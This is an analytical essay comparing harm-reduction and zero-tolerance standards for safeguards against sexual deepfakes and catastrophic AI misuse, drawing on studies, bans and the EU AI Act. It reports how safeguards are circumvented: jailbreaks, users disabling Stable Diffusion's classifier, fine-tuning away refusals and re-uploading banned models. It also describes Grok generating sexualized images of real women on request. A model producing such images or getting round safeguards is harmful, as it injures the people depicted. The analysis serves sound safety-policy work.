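# Harm reduction and zero tolerance in preventing misuse of AI models: sexual deepfakes compared with catastrophic misuse

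## Sexual deepfakes, catastrophic misuse and the safeguards against them

Misuse of an AI model means deliberately using it to do harm. It ranges from a pupil making a fake nude picture of a classmate to a group seeking a model's help with a biological weapon. Developers, websites and governments respond with safeguards, which are measures inside the model or around it for stopping misuse. No safeguard stops every attempt, and the misuse that still succeeds is called leakage. People disagree about how much leakage to accept. Supporters of harm reduction judge a safeguard by how much it reduces harm and accept that some harm will remain, while supporters of zero tolerance treat every instance of misuse as unacceptable.

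The disagreement between harm reduction and zero tolerance differs with the type of misuse. A sexual deepfake is a realistic AI-made nude or sexual image or video of a real person who did not consent to it. Catastrophic misuse is deliberate use of a model that contributes to mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Many of the same safeguards are used against both, which raises the question of whether the same standard should apply.

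### How a photograph becomes a sexual deepfake

A nudification tool is an app, site or model that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual deepfake. The user uploads a picture, perhaps from a yearbook or social media account, and within minutes receives a version in which the person appears undressed. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes some apps that also place the person in sexual positions. Most of the people in these images are women and girls. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) reports nearly 200 such programs, all usable without technical skill. Many label their output as AI-generated, but Ding and Suresh argue that the label does little for the victim, because the image damages her health, reputation and relationships even when viewers know it is fake.

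*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the supply chain behind the app. A developer such as Stability AI or Alibaba trains a general image or video model and lets anyone download it. The model then spreads through model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai. Other people download it and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on sexual images or pictures of one particular person. They upload the adapted version, and someone else may adapt it again. An app operator puts a simple interface on one of these versions, so the user needs only a photograph. A user with some technical skill can skip the app and run the model at home.

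DreamBooth, which appeared in September 2022, teaches an image model a specific person's appearance from three to five pictures. People misusing the new image models had mostly targeted celebrities until then, but DreamBooth made anyone with a few photographs online a possible target. By September 2023, 34 providers of synthetic sexual images drew over 24 million unique visitors in a single month, according to figures from the research firm Graphika cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

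The chain also depends on businesses that don't handle the models themselves. Ding and colleagues sorted the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into 11 categories, including the search engines and app stores where users find the tools and the payment processors that operators use to collect money. Someone could intervene at each of these points. Kamachee and colleagues regard developers and distribution platforms as the critical bottlenecks.

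### What counts as catastrophic

Developers and lawmakers have set numerical thresholds for the worst kinds of misuse. In August 2025 xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, said it focused on requests posing a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. The next month California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a law on the most advanced models that set the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. By the end of December xAI (2025) had replaced its own figures with the state's definition.

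The statutory term, "catastrophic risk", does not exactly match catastrophic misuse. It includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. It includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so that clause excludes an attack that a criminal directs step by step, which would count as catastrophic misuse. It also includes a model evading its developer's control, which catastrophic misuse leaves out because it need not involve misuse by anyone. Because the definition refers to a "single incident", the harm from thousands of separate sexual deepfakes does not add up to a catastrophe under a definition of this kind, however large the total.

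The California Legislature made a further exception for information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The exception is based on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. A model that repeats an encyclopedia entry about a disease gives almost no uplift to someone who wants to spread it, while a model that works out why a novice's laboratory procedure keeps failing might give a lot. Uplift also describes what changed with sexual deepfakes. A skilled Photoshop user could fake a nude photograph long before 2022, but the new models removed the need for skill and time.

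Developers have concentrated their safeguards against catastrophic misuse on biology and cyberattacks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 12 developers and found that the policies tend to focus on categories fixed in advance, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive cyber operations (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Meta's policy names cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons as the most urgent areas, according to the Future of Life Institute (*Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025). In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

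Nuclear weapons get less attention because xAI judged that strict controls on nuclear material stop a would-be bomb-maker from acting on anything its models might tell him. In 2025 xAI relied on training its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks, because outside testers had found them less capable than a human professional at offensive tasks. By June 2026, xAI (2026) judged that the most advanced models could give attackers meaningful uplift when set up to carry out tasks on their own, and it also listed filters and monitoring among its defenses.

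### The safeguards in order

Before training a model, developers can filter its training data, removing nude and sexual images to make sexual deepfakes harder to produce and the relevant science to do the same for weapons. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as assisting in weapon development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Filtering has limits in both areas. A filter can check images against databases of known child abuse material, but, as Ding and Suresh point out, a picture of an adult does not show whether she consented. In cybersecurity, the dangerous skill is largely the one customers pay for, because a model that writes good code is also useful for attacking code.

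The next safeguard is refusal training, in which human raters score a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the answers they prefer, including polite refusals of harmful requests. Developers also attack their own models and train them to resist the attacks that worked. They worry most about jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful tasks. Refusal training has become more robust, but Bengio and colleagues cite tests in which sophisticated attackers with ten tries still got past models' safeguards about half the time.

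Because a model may fail to refuse, many providers add classifiers, which are separate programs that inspect what the user sends and what the model produces, and block what looks dangerous. xAI runs filters that return a short refusal when they detect a narrow set of topics in biology and chemistry. A classifier can also block a legitimate request, such as one from a virologist, which is called a false positive. Classifiers that read text are nearly useless against nudification tools, because the user supplies only a photograph and the person who runs the tool built it to produce the images a filter would block.

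Access controls determine who may use a model and for what. They can be as light as registration with an email address. They can also give some users more access than the public. For example, xAI may reserve a model's full functions for trusted partners and government agencies. Once people are using the model, the provider can monitor them, suspend accounts and, in an emergency, shut the system down.

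The remaining safeguards operate outside the developer's service. Distribution platforms can refuse to host models that people have adapted for abuse. Kamachee and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses, after new regulation and pressure from payment processors, and that users then organized to re-upload more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Takedown removes the images themselves. The Take It Down Act, a US federal law, requires platforms to remove sexual images that people report to them. States have their own laws, 63 of which Ding and colleagues reviewed.

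Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Brussels Times (2026) reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* that, on the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. The ban also covers general-purpose systems. According to TechCentral.ie, in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers must build in adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they offer a system in the EU.

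California's law on catastrophic risk is less strict. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risk, but lets them choose their safeguards. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The safeguards a developer can use depend on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the provider's service, so the provider can monitor, patch and withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and run or alter the model themselves.

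Two image models from 2022 illustrate the difference. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a hosted model. The company had filtered sexual content from the training data, and it blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, screened the finished pictures, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual content out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual deepfakes at scale. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August with open weights, a license and a classifier for sexual content. Users could switch off the classifier and ignore the license, and versions derived from the model became effective tools for making sexual deepfakes. Stability AI had also trained its model on data that included a good deal of sexual material, so openness was not the only difference.

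| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Works | Survives release, but fine-tuning can add the missing ability |
| Refusal training | Works, subject to jailbreaks | Survives release until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Classifiers | Run on the provider's computers | Users can remove them |
| Access controls | Provider chooses who gets in | End once anyone can download the model |
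| Monitoring and account bans | Provider sees use and can cut it off | Developer sees nothing and has no account to ban |
| Moderation by distribution platforms | Not needed while the weights stay private | Removes copies from a site, not from users' computers |
| Takedown and law | Reach the provider, its users and the images | Reach developers, platforms, apps, users and images, but cannot recall copies |

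Hosting a model gives the provider the means to act against misuse, but the provider still has to use them. Grok is hosted, yet in late December 2025 users applied its image-editing feature to photographs of real people, and at the peak it generated up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour.

### Two safeguards that each stop 95% of attempts

In both of its 2025 frameworks, xAI made a model's release conditional on it answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about dangerous biology and chemistry on an internal test. xAI developed the test with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The test uses a prepared set of questions and does not measure how the safeguards hold up against someone who keeps trying, or what a person could do with the answers that get through.

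Suppose one company's safeguard stops 95% of attempts to make a sexual deepfake, and another's stops 95% of attempts to get real help with a dangerous pathogen. If each faces 1,000 attempts, 50 deepfakes and 50 instances of pathogen help get through. Someone could call the first safeguard a success and the second a failure, although both fail at the same rate. What, if anything, would justify judging them differently?

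## Harm reduction: judging controls by how much abuse they prevent

Calling the deepfake safeguard a success even though 50 deepfakes got through is an example of harm reduction reasoning. The idea comes from drug policy. In the 1980s, when shared needles were spreading hepatitis and HIV, health services in cities such as Amsterdam and Liverpool began giving sterile needles to people who injected drugs, without requiring them to stop first. They judged the programs by how many infections and deaths they prevented. Critics objected that this condoned drug use. Supporters answered that people would inject anyway, and that fewer would die if they had clean needles.

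Controls on sexual deepfakes can be judged by the same method as needle programs, which is to compare the harm that occurs with a measure in place to the harm that would occur without it. The measure is worth adopting if the difference outweighs its drawbacks, even if much harm remains. Needle programs also give people who inject drugs a safer way to do what they already want to do, and those people run most of the risk themselves. That part of the approach does not carry over to sexual deepfakes, because the woman depicted had no say in it and nobody proposes to supply offenders with a safer version.

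### Counting prevented abuse

Let A be the number of sexual deepfakes people would make without a safeguard, and L the leakage with it in place. The share of abuse prevented is then

$$1 - \frac{L}{A}$$

With 1,000 attempts and 50 successes, the share is 95%.

Both numbers are hard to obtain. Nobody can observe A once the safeguard exists, so researchers have to estimate it from an earlier period, another country or a similar model without the safeguard. L has to include the deepfakes that blocked users go on to make with other tools (displacement). Suppose the safeguard blocks 950 of 1,000 attempts, and 40% of the blocked users succeed with another app. Their 380 deepfakes bring the leakage to 430, so the share prevented is 57%. If 90% of them succeed with another app, the share prevented falls below 10%. A company that tests only its own model would report 95% in both cases.

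Harm reduction suits sexual deepfakes because the harm comes in many separate instances. If a safeguard stops 95 of 100 deepfakes, each of a different woman, then 95 women are better off even though the safeguard failed the other five.

### Is the cat out of the bag?

A developer might reason that safeguards are wasted effort because anyone whom a new model refuses can use an open-weight video model that is already public, such as Alibaba's Wan 2.x or Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. It amounts to claiming that displacement is close to 100%.

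They reply first that many offenders are not very determined. A substantial fraction are teenagers, and many have little technical skill. An adult with a powerful computer and a free weekend can probably find an old model and learn to run it, but a 15-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate that afternoon may give up if he finds no app for it in the app store and the chatbot on his phone refuses. Safeguards deter such people by adding friction, the extra time, effort or money it takes to get around them.

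Kamachee and colleagues use online piracy as evidence that friction changes behavior. Pirated films have been available for decades to anyone who looks hard enough, but a 2023 Hudson Institute article they cite reported that legal sales rose 11–14% when search engines removed links to pirated content. A 2017 study in *Communications of the ACM* concluded that users shifted toward legal sources even when search engines only ranked piracy sites lower.

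The comparison with piracy is weak because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy the same film, and the sales figures measure those purchases, but no lawful product offers a nude picture of a classmate who has not agreed to one. An offender might therefore search harder because he has no substitute, or he might drop the idea because it was only a passing one. The 11–14% rise in legal sales also doesn't show how much piracy fell. The piracy research supports the more modest claim that people respond to how easy something is to find, even when it can still be found.

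Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices set norms, because the first widely used tools shape what users expect and what later developers build on. LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, appeared in March 2022. Researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many systems on the original, including Stable Diffusion models that people still use. Safeguards can also make it easier for a law to target people who deliberately break them.

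The LAION case is good evidence that a careless early choice persists, but weaker evidence that other developers will copy a careful one. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 with extensive safeguards, and Stability AI did not follow that example when it released Stable Diffusion four months later.

### When Stability AI filtered its training data

Stability AI's releases of three model families came close to being an experiment in filtering training data. Between August and October 2022, it released the Stable Diffusion 1.x models, trained on web images with little filtering. In November it released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after using an automated filter to remove adult content from the training images. In July 2023 it released SDXL, without describing how it had handled sexual content in the training data.

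Kamachee and colleagues compared how people used the three families on Civitai, a model-sharing platform. For each family, they added up the hits from three searches for sexual content. They also took the models users had adapted from each family and divided the number tagged as sexual by the number without the tag. The last column below shows the number without the tag, calculated by dividing their count of sexual models by their ratio.

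| Family | Search hits for sexual content | Adapted models tagged as sexual | Ratio of sexual to other models | Other adapted models (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | at least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 128 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | at least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

The first and third totals are minimums because Civitai shows no more than 100,000 results per search.

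Users built 199 times as many sexual models on 1.x as on the filtered 2.x family. Most of that gap reflects 2.x's unpopularity, since users also built about 81 times as many ordinary models on 1.x. Relative to ordinary models, sexual ones were about 2.5 times as common on 1.x as on 2.x.

The filter may have made 2.0 unpopular. On Reddit, one user called 2.0 poor for celebrities, artists and sexual content, and another wrote that people had abandoned it because it could not generate anything sexual. If that is why they left, the filter reduced ordinary uses as well as sexual ones. But Stability AI had changed other things in 2.0, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that the model's architecture or the community's preferences may explain part of the difference. The comparison therefore establishes an association between filtering and less sexual use, but not how much of the drop the filter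 caused.

Users who disliked 2.0 could also keep making sexual images with 1.x, which they had already downloaded. The 128 hits measure only what people did with one family of models, and the total number of sexual images may not have fallen.

Users' rejection of 2.0 also seems to have influenced how Stability AI developed SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues believe the company went back to training on sexual images. Stability AI did not disclose the details, so they infer this partly from the sharp rise in sexual use. If they are right, the company gave up a filter that worked well enough to drive users away. When only one developer filters, it loses users to its rivals, which is a reason to ask every developer to filter.

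Filters also vary in quality. Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content from all the training data for Wan 2.1. In late 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched six Reddit forums for mentions of ten popular open-weight video models. Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the mentions on the three forums for sexual content, compared with 16% on the three ordinary ones. The researchers asked all ten developers about their safeguards and received one brief reply, so outsiders cannot tell why Alibaba's filter seems to have achieved so little.

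All these figures concern AI-made sexual content in general, much of which does not depict real people. For legal and ethical reasons, Kamachee and colleagues did not search for sexual deepfakes. They assumed that models popular for making sexual content in general are also popular for making sexual deepfakes.

### Bans, withdrawals and where users went

Civitai's ban on models of real people in May 2025 is a more direct test, because those models are a main tool for making sexual deepfakes. The news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow to the nonconsensual AI porn ecosystem". Kamachee and colleagues report that users moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

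The 5,000 models that users saved are equal to about one in seven of the nearly 35,000 models of real people that researchers have found available for download since late 2022. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization based in London, cites the larger count in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a market study funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. But the two counts come from different researchers, and users may well have saved the most popular models first, in which case the ban prevented less abuse than the proportion suggests. In May 2026, a year after the ban, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for coded terms often associated with sexual deepfakes and found over 29,000 models. A coded term in a model's name doesn't prove what the model is for, but models for making sexual deepfakes were clearly still available.

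An earlier ban also had mixed results. In February 2018 Reddit closed r/deepfakes, a forum with over 90,000 subscribers where users put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. According to Ding and colleagues, many users moved to MrDeepFakes, a site that combined a forum with a place to publish the results. Ding and Suresh report that the site had more than a billion views by 2023. The ban helped in that Reddit's ordinary users no longer came across the forum. But the people who moved now had their own site, where experienced members taught newcomers, so the move may have made the remaining abuse more skilled.

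Regulators have removed some tools from whole countries. In late 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, formally warned an unnamed UK-based company. The company then withdrew three of the world's most widely used nudification services from Australia, where they had been getting about 100,000 visits a month, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said she believed the withdrawal would have a tangible effect on the number of schoolchildren who fall victim, but this was a prediction. The visit figure covers only the traffic these three services lost, and some of their visitors may have switched to another service.

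In the UK, the regulator Ofcom fined the company behind the site Undress.cc £50,000 for not having proper age checks. The company had already blocked British users shortly after Ofcom opened its investigation. Yet on 1 April 2026, ISD found 163 nudification sites that still appeared to be accessible from the UK, and only two verified that users were adults. There are also signs of displacement in the pornography market. Biometric Update reports that Ofcom considered big increases in traffic at some sites when it chose whom to investigate, and that large providers that introduced the compulsory age checks complain of losing users to sites that didn't.

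App stores have had to remove nudification apps more than once. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, reported over 100 of these apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and each company removed more than two dozen. The group's follow-up report, *Dangerous by Design*, identified more apps, of which Apple removed 15 and Google seven. ISD easily found such apps in March by searching for common terms, but by June the same searches no longer returned them.

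In November 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics cast doubt on that apparent progress when it described a network of more than 400 apps and websites. They looked like pet-photo editors, language tutors and workout coaches, and showed their deepfake features only to some users. IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* reports that 27 of the apps were available on Google Play in September, with over 350,000 downloads between them. The network had apparently been publishing apps for about a year, so it was probably already operating in June, when ISD's searches found nothing. Apple removed 19 of the apps after journalists asked about them. Google had already removed most of those in its store, and Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the network.

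An opponent of harm reduction would say that when the stores removed the visible apps, hidden ones took their place. A supporter would reply that a boy who types an obvious search term into the store no longer finds the app, so the operator has to reach him through advertisements, which Meta can block. Download figures don't show how much abuse the removals prevented. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, puts the combined downloads of 38 apps found earlier in the year at 483 million, far more than the disguised apps had, but many of the people who downloaded those 38 apps probably wanted an ordinary photo editor.

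There are many substitutes in any case. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the Apple and Google stores and made nude deepfakes with 109 of them, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). Most of those apps are marketed as harmless fun, so a ban on apps that advertise nudification would miss them.

These cases show where some users went, but not what proportion went there, which is needed to calculate how much abuse was prevented. Researchers could estimate that proportion from the Australian withdrawal by tracking Australian visits to all the other nudification tools before and after the three services left. They could use New Zealand, where nothing changed, to estimate what would have happened anyway. If the other tools gained 60,000 monthly visits beyond that estimate, displacement would be about 60%. This method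 would still miss people who ran a model at home or disguised their location.

### Grok before and after its restrictions

Grok is the clearest case of a single provider making abuse easy and then harder. Kamachee and colleagues included Grok's video generator in their Reddit study in November 2025, when it looked less worrying than the open-weight models. Its share of the discussion on sexual forums was 0.58 times its share on ordinary ones, compared with 1.39 times for Wan 2.x. A few weeks later, users of the social network X, which has Grok built in, began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress them.

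Estimates of Grok's output vary. The peak of 7,751 images an hour is one researcher's count for a single hour on 8 January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million images between 29 December and 8 January, according to the Hungarian news site 444. That averages over 11,000 an hour across the 11 days, well above the supposed peak, so the two counts must cover different things.

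On 9 January X limited access to paying users, and on 14 January it added more safeguards against edits that undress people. ISD counted over 428,000 posts from the start of November to 1 April that asked Grok to alter a woman's clothing or appearance. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok appeared to have stopped producing the requested edits.

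If so, the restrictions cut one of the world's largest sources of such images to a small fraction within weeks. However, ISD counted requests and did not measure how many still succeeded. Requests peaked at the height of the press coverage, so they may have fallen partly because some users lost interest. Other users may have found that Grok no longer complied and moved to another tool. The restrictions also did not undo the earlier damage, since sexualized images from December were still accessible on X in late March.

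The episode does count against the cat-out-of-the-bag argument. Nudification tools had been easy to find for years before December 2025, yet once X had the function, users produced a huge number of images within days. It is hard to believe that they would all have gone to a nudification site otherwise. Since making abuse easier led to much more of it, making it harder should reduce it, though perhaps by less, because people who have learned that such images are possible may look for another way to make them.

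### Visits, victims and the baseline

The broadest figures are counts of traffic to nudification sites. Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* recorded almost 21 million monthly visits to 31 sites in May 2025. ISD later identified 181 sites and estimated that they received a combined total of over 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. ISD concludes that the market has grown since 2023, and Patane (2026), in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report for Graphika, describes services that continue to expand and adapt.

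The growth is probably real, but these numbers cannot measure its size because each count used a different list of sites. ISD's list for 2026 includes face-swapping sites and general image editors that lack safeguards, so some of the 40 million had innocent purposes. Someone who visited three sites is counted three times. But the list leaves out Telegram bots and models that people run at home. ISD says it did not try to quantify the scale of the abuse or the harm.

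Safeguards can be preventing abuse even when traffic is rising, because they should be judged against the traffic there would have been without them. That baseline has been rising too, as the tools have become better and cheaper, with some services charging as little as $1 per picture. If abuse doubled but would have tripled without safeguards, then the safeguards prevented a third of the abuse that would otherwise have occurred.

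ISD's figures are more useful for deciding where to add friction. About 52% of visits to the ten most popular sites came from people who went straight to the address. Another 25% came from search engines, 16% from links on other websites, 4% from social media and 3% from display advertising. Cutting the sites off from search engines, social networks and advertisers would affect just under a third of visits at first. The effect could grow, since most people who now type in the address must have learned it somewhere.

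Counting victims would be better than counting visits, but most victims never report the abuse, and some never learn of it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images, helps run a service through which children can report sexual images of themselves. IWF analysts confirmed more AI-made or otherwise manipulated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Part of the increase could come from greater awareness of the service, and children have been able to indicate that an image is fake only since 2025. Still, the figure is based on reports from actual victims, and it moved in the same direction as the traffic.

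### When one image is the whole harm

Even if prevented abuse could be counted perfectly, judging controls by the count would still be open to objection. A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of her gains nothing from learning that a safeguard stopped 95 others. Ding and Suresh take the survivor's perspective and criticize measures that act only after an image exists. A platform that counted removed copies would record a success if its takedown system removed most of them. But the victim has to find and report the copies while new ones appear, and she may lack the strength or money to keep going.

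How much abuse a control appears to prevent can depend on whether images or victims are counted. Suppose 100 users each make ten images of a different woman, and a provider then limits every user to one image. The number of images falls by 90%, from 1,000 to 100, but there are still 100 victims. Counting only victims would also be misleading. On X, users often added one degrading request after another under the same woman's photograph, and the tenth image could well have made things worse for her. A sensible measure would count victims first and then take into account how many images there are of each, how explicit they are and how far they have spread.

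Supporters of harm reduction can accept all of this, because it concerns what to count. Answering the girl is harder. Without calling her case acceptable, they can tell her that the safeguard lowered every girl's risk at the school before anyone knew who the victims would be, and that rejecting it for being imperfect would have left more girls in her position. They can also support takedown, prosecution and compensation when the safeguard fails to protect someone.

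People who take a harm reduction approach also have to weigh the costs of controls. Kamachee and colleagues don't call for banning powerful open-weight models, which they value for open research and for spreading power more widely. They think better safeguards could substantially reduce abuse without a ban. They also note that adults can use the same technology to make sexual images of themselves or of people who have agreed, and that the law in some places probably protects this. Someone who regards every sexual deepfake as intolerable might accept the loss of these benefits, as the EU did in part when it banned nudification tools.

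A company can use harm reduction to rank two safeguards, but not to decide when either is good enough. A company that stops 95% of attempts should go on to 99% if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, and the same reasoning applies again at 99%. The method sets no limit on how much misuse can get through before the model should not be released.

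## Zero tolerance: a total ban and a requirement of zero failures

People use "zero tolerance" for three different policies. Only one of them limits how often a safeguard may fail, and it sets that limit at zero.

The most familiar meaning of zero tolerance is a ban without exceptions, under which nobody may do the thing for any reason or in any amount. Another is enforcement without discretion, in which officials must punish every violation they find, regardless of how serious it is. US customs and Coast Guard officers gave the phrase this meaning in 1988, when they began seizing whole boats after finding traces of drugs on them. A zero-failure requirement applies to the people trying to prevent the misuse. Under it, their safeguards are inadequate if even one misuse succeeds or if there is even one way to achieve it.

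A total ban does not imply a requirement of zero failures. Every country forbids murder, but few people would conclude from a single murder that the police had failed, or that shops should stop selling kitchen knives. The ban applies to the murderer and doesn't settle how hard the police and shopkeepers must work to stop him. Someone who finds every murder intolerable can still judge a police force by whether murders are falling. Enforcement without discretion doesn't imply zero failures either. The officers of 1988 could seize every boat on which they found drugs and still miss drugs on boats they didn't search.

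### Whom the EU ban binds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibited practices to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. One is selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other is doing the same with a system that makes child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's work on the ban with Arba Kokalari, described it as "stopping it at source", according to TechCentral.ie.

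The ban's conditions are narrower than that description, and they differ for the people who supply a system and the people who use it.

| Who | What the ban forbids | Does one sexual deepfake prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system intended to make the material | Offering the system | Proof of an output is unnecessary, because offering the system is the breach |
| Provider of any other system | Offering it without reasonable and adequate safeguards, when the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result | No |
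| Deployer, a person or organization using a system | Using it for the purpose of making the material | Yes |

The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use, so the ban probably does not cover a 15-year-old who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph. His liability would then depend on national criminal law. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated systems, found that national rules on digital sexual violence still varied widely. It supported the addition to the AI Act because the change would hold providers and deployers accountable. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make publishing such images a crime.

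The ban also has exceptions. An app may make nude pictures of real people if it reliably collects their consent, and doctors may use AI to depict a patient's body. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish pictures or realistic ones that reveal no intimate parts. Editing a picture to put a woman in an opaque bikini would therefore usually be lawful, although many of the users who humiliated women with Grok asked for that.

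### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

For a general-purpose image generator, the ban works in two steps. An authority must first establish that the prohibited material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, without significant technical modification. A single result that nobody can repeat would not qualify. If this condition is met, the authority considers whether the provider has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to "reliably prevent" the material and to correct observed or reported misuse.

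The European Union explains these words in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a regulation. The measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material, taking into account foreseeable attempts to circumvent them. Its examples are familiar safeguards, such as filtering training data and detecting abuse.

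The article's "reliably prevent" is hard to read as "prevent without a single failure", particularly since the same sentence requires providers to correct misuse that has already happened. Legislators would have had no reason to include that duty if one misuse always put the provider in breach. A campaigner could still argue that a filter with a known gap is unlawful, because "reliably prevent" is stricter than the recital's "sufficiently reduce" and a recital cannot override the article it explains.

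A safeguard that stops 95% of 1,000 attempts lets 50 sexual deepfakes through. Its provider would have a good defense if no comparable company did much better and the provider closed each gap soon after learning of it. The defense would be poor if rivals stopped 99% with filters the provider could easily have installed, or if the provider had known about the gap for months. The same 50 deepfakes could therefore be compatible with the law in one case and evidence of a breach in the other. Matching the rest of the industry isn't enough, because the measures must also "sufficiently" reduce the likelihood of sexual deepfakes, and the regulation doesn't define that as a percentage.

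Some systems would fail on any reading of the rule. In July 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that a European watchdog had tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. The user doesn't have to modify the tool, and the provider can hardly call the result unforeseeable.

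The European Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines that explain how the ban applies. They are meant to complement its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which it describes as non-binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the law means, so a provider that follows the guidelines could still lose in court.

Legislators had a reason not to require zero failures, since such a requirement would have been much harder to defend as proportionate. The ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, and EU law requires such restrictions to be proportionate. The European Union defended the ban as proportionate partly because providers of general systems only have to take reasonable and adequate measures. Even DALL-E 2 produced some sexual content despite its safeguards. If one such result counted as a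 breach, few general image generators could stay on the market.

### Enforcement with discretion

The EU ban also allows discretion in enforcement. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the Commission has powers over systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, which would include Grok on X. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the office supervises, the office has four months to say whether it will, and it may decline if it gives reasons.

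The AI Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would thus face a fine of at most €70,000. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which may worry such a business more. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

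On the day the ban took effect, Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, described how people could still make such images by signing up with an email address, with the first few pictures free. Authorities had not had time to enforce the ban, so this is not evidence against it, but it illustrates that we can infer little from the start of a ban about how much abuse continues.

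### The UK ban and the 48-hour rule

In December 2025 the UK government announced its own ban. Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'* reports that new laws would make it illegal to create or distribute AI tools that edit pictures to make people appear undressed. Kerry Smith, chief executive of the Internet Watch Foundation, said these apps have "no reason to exist as a product".

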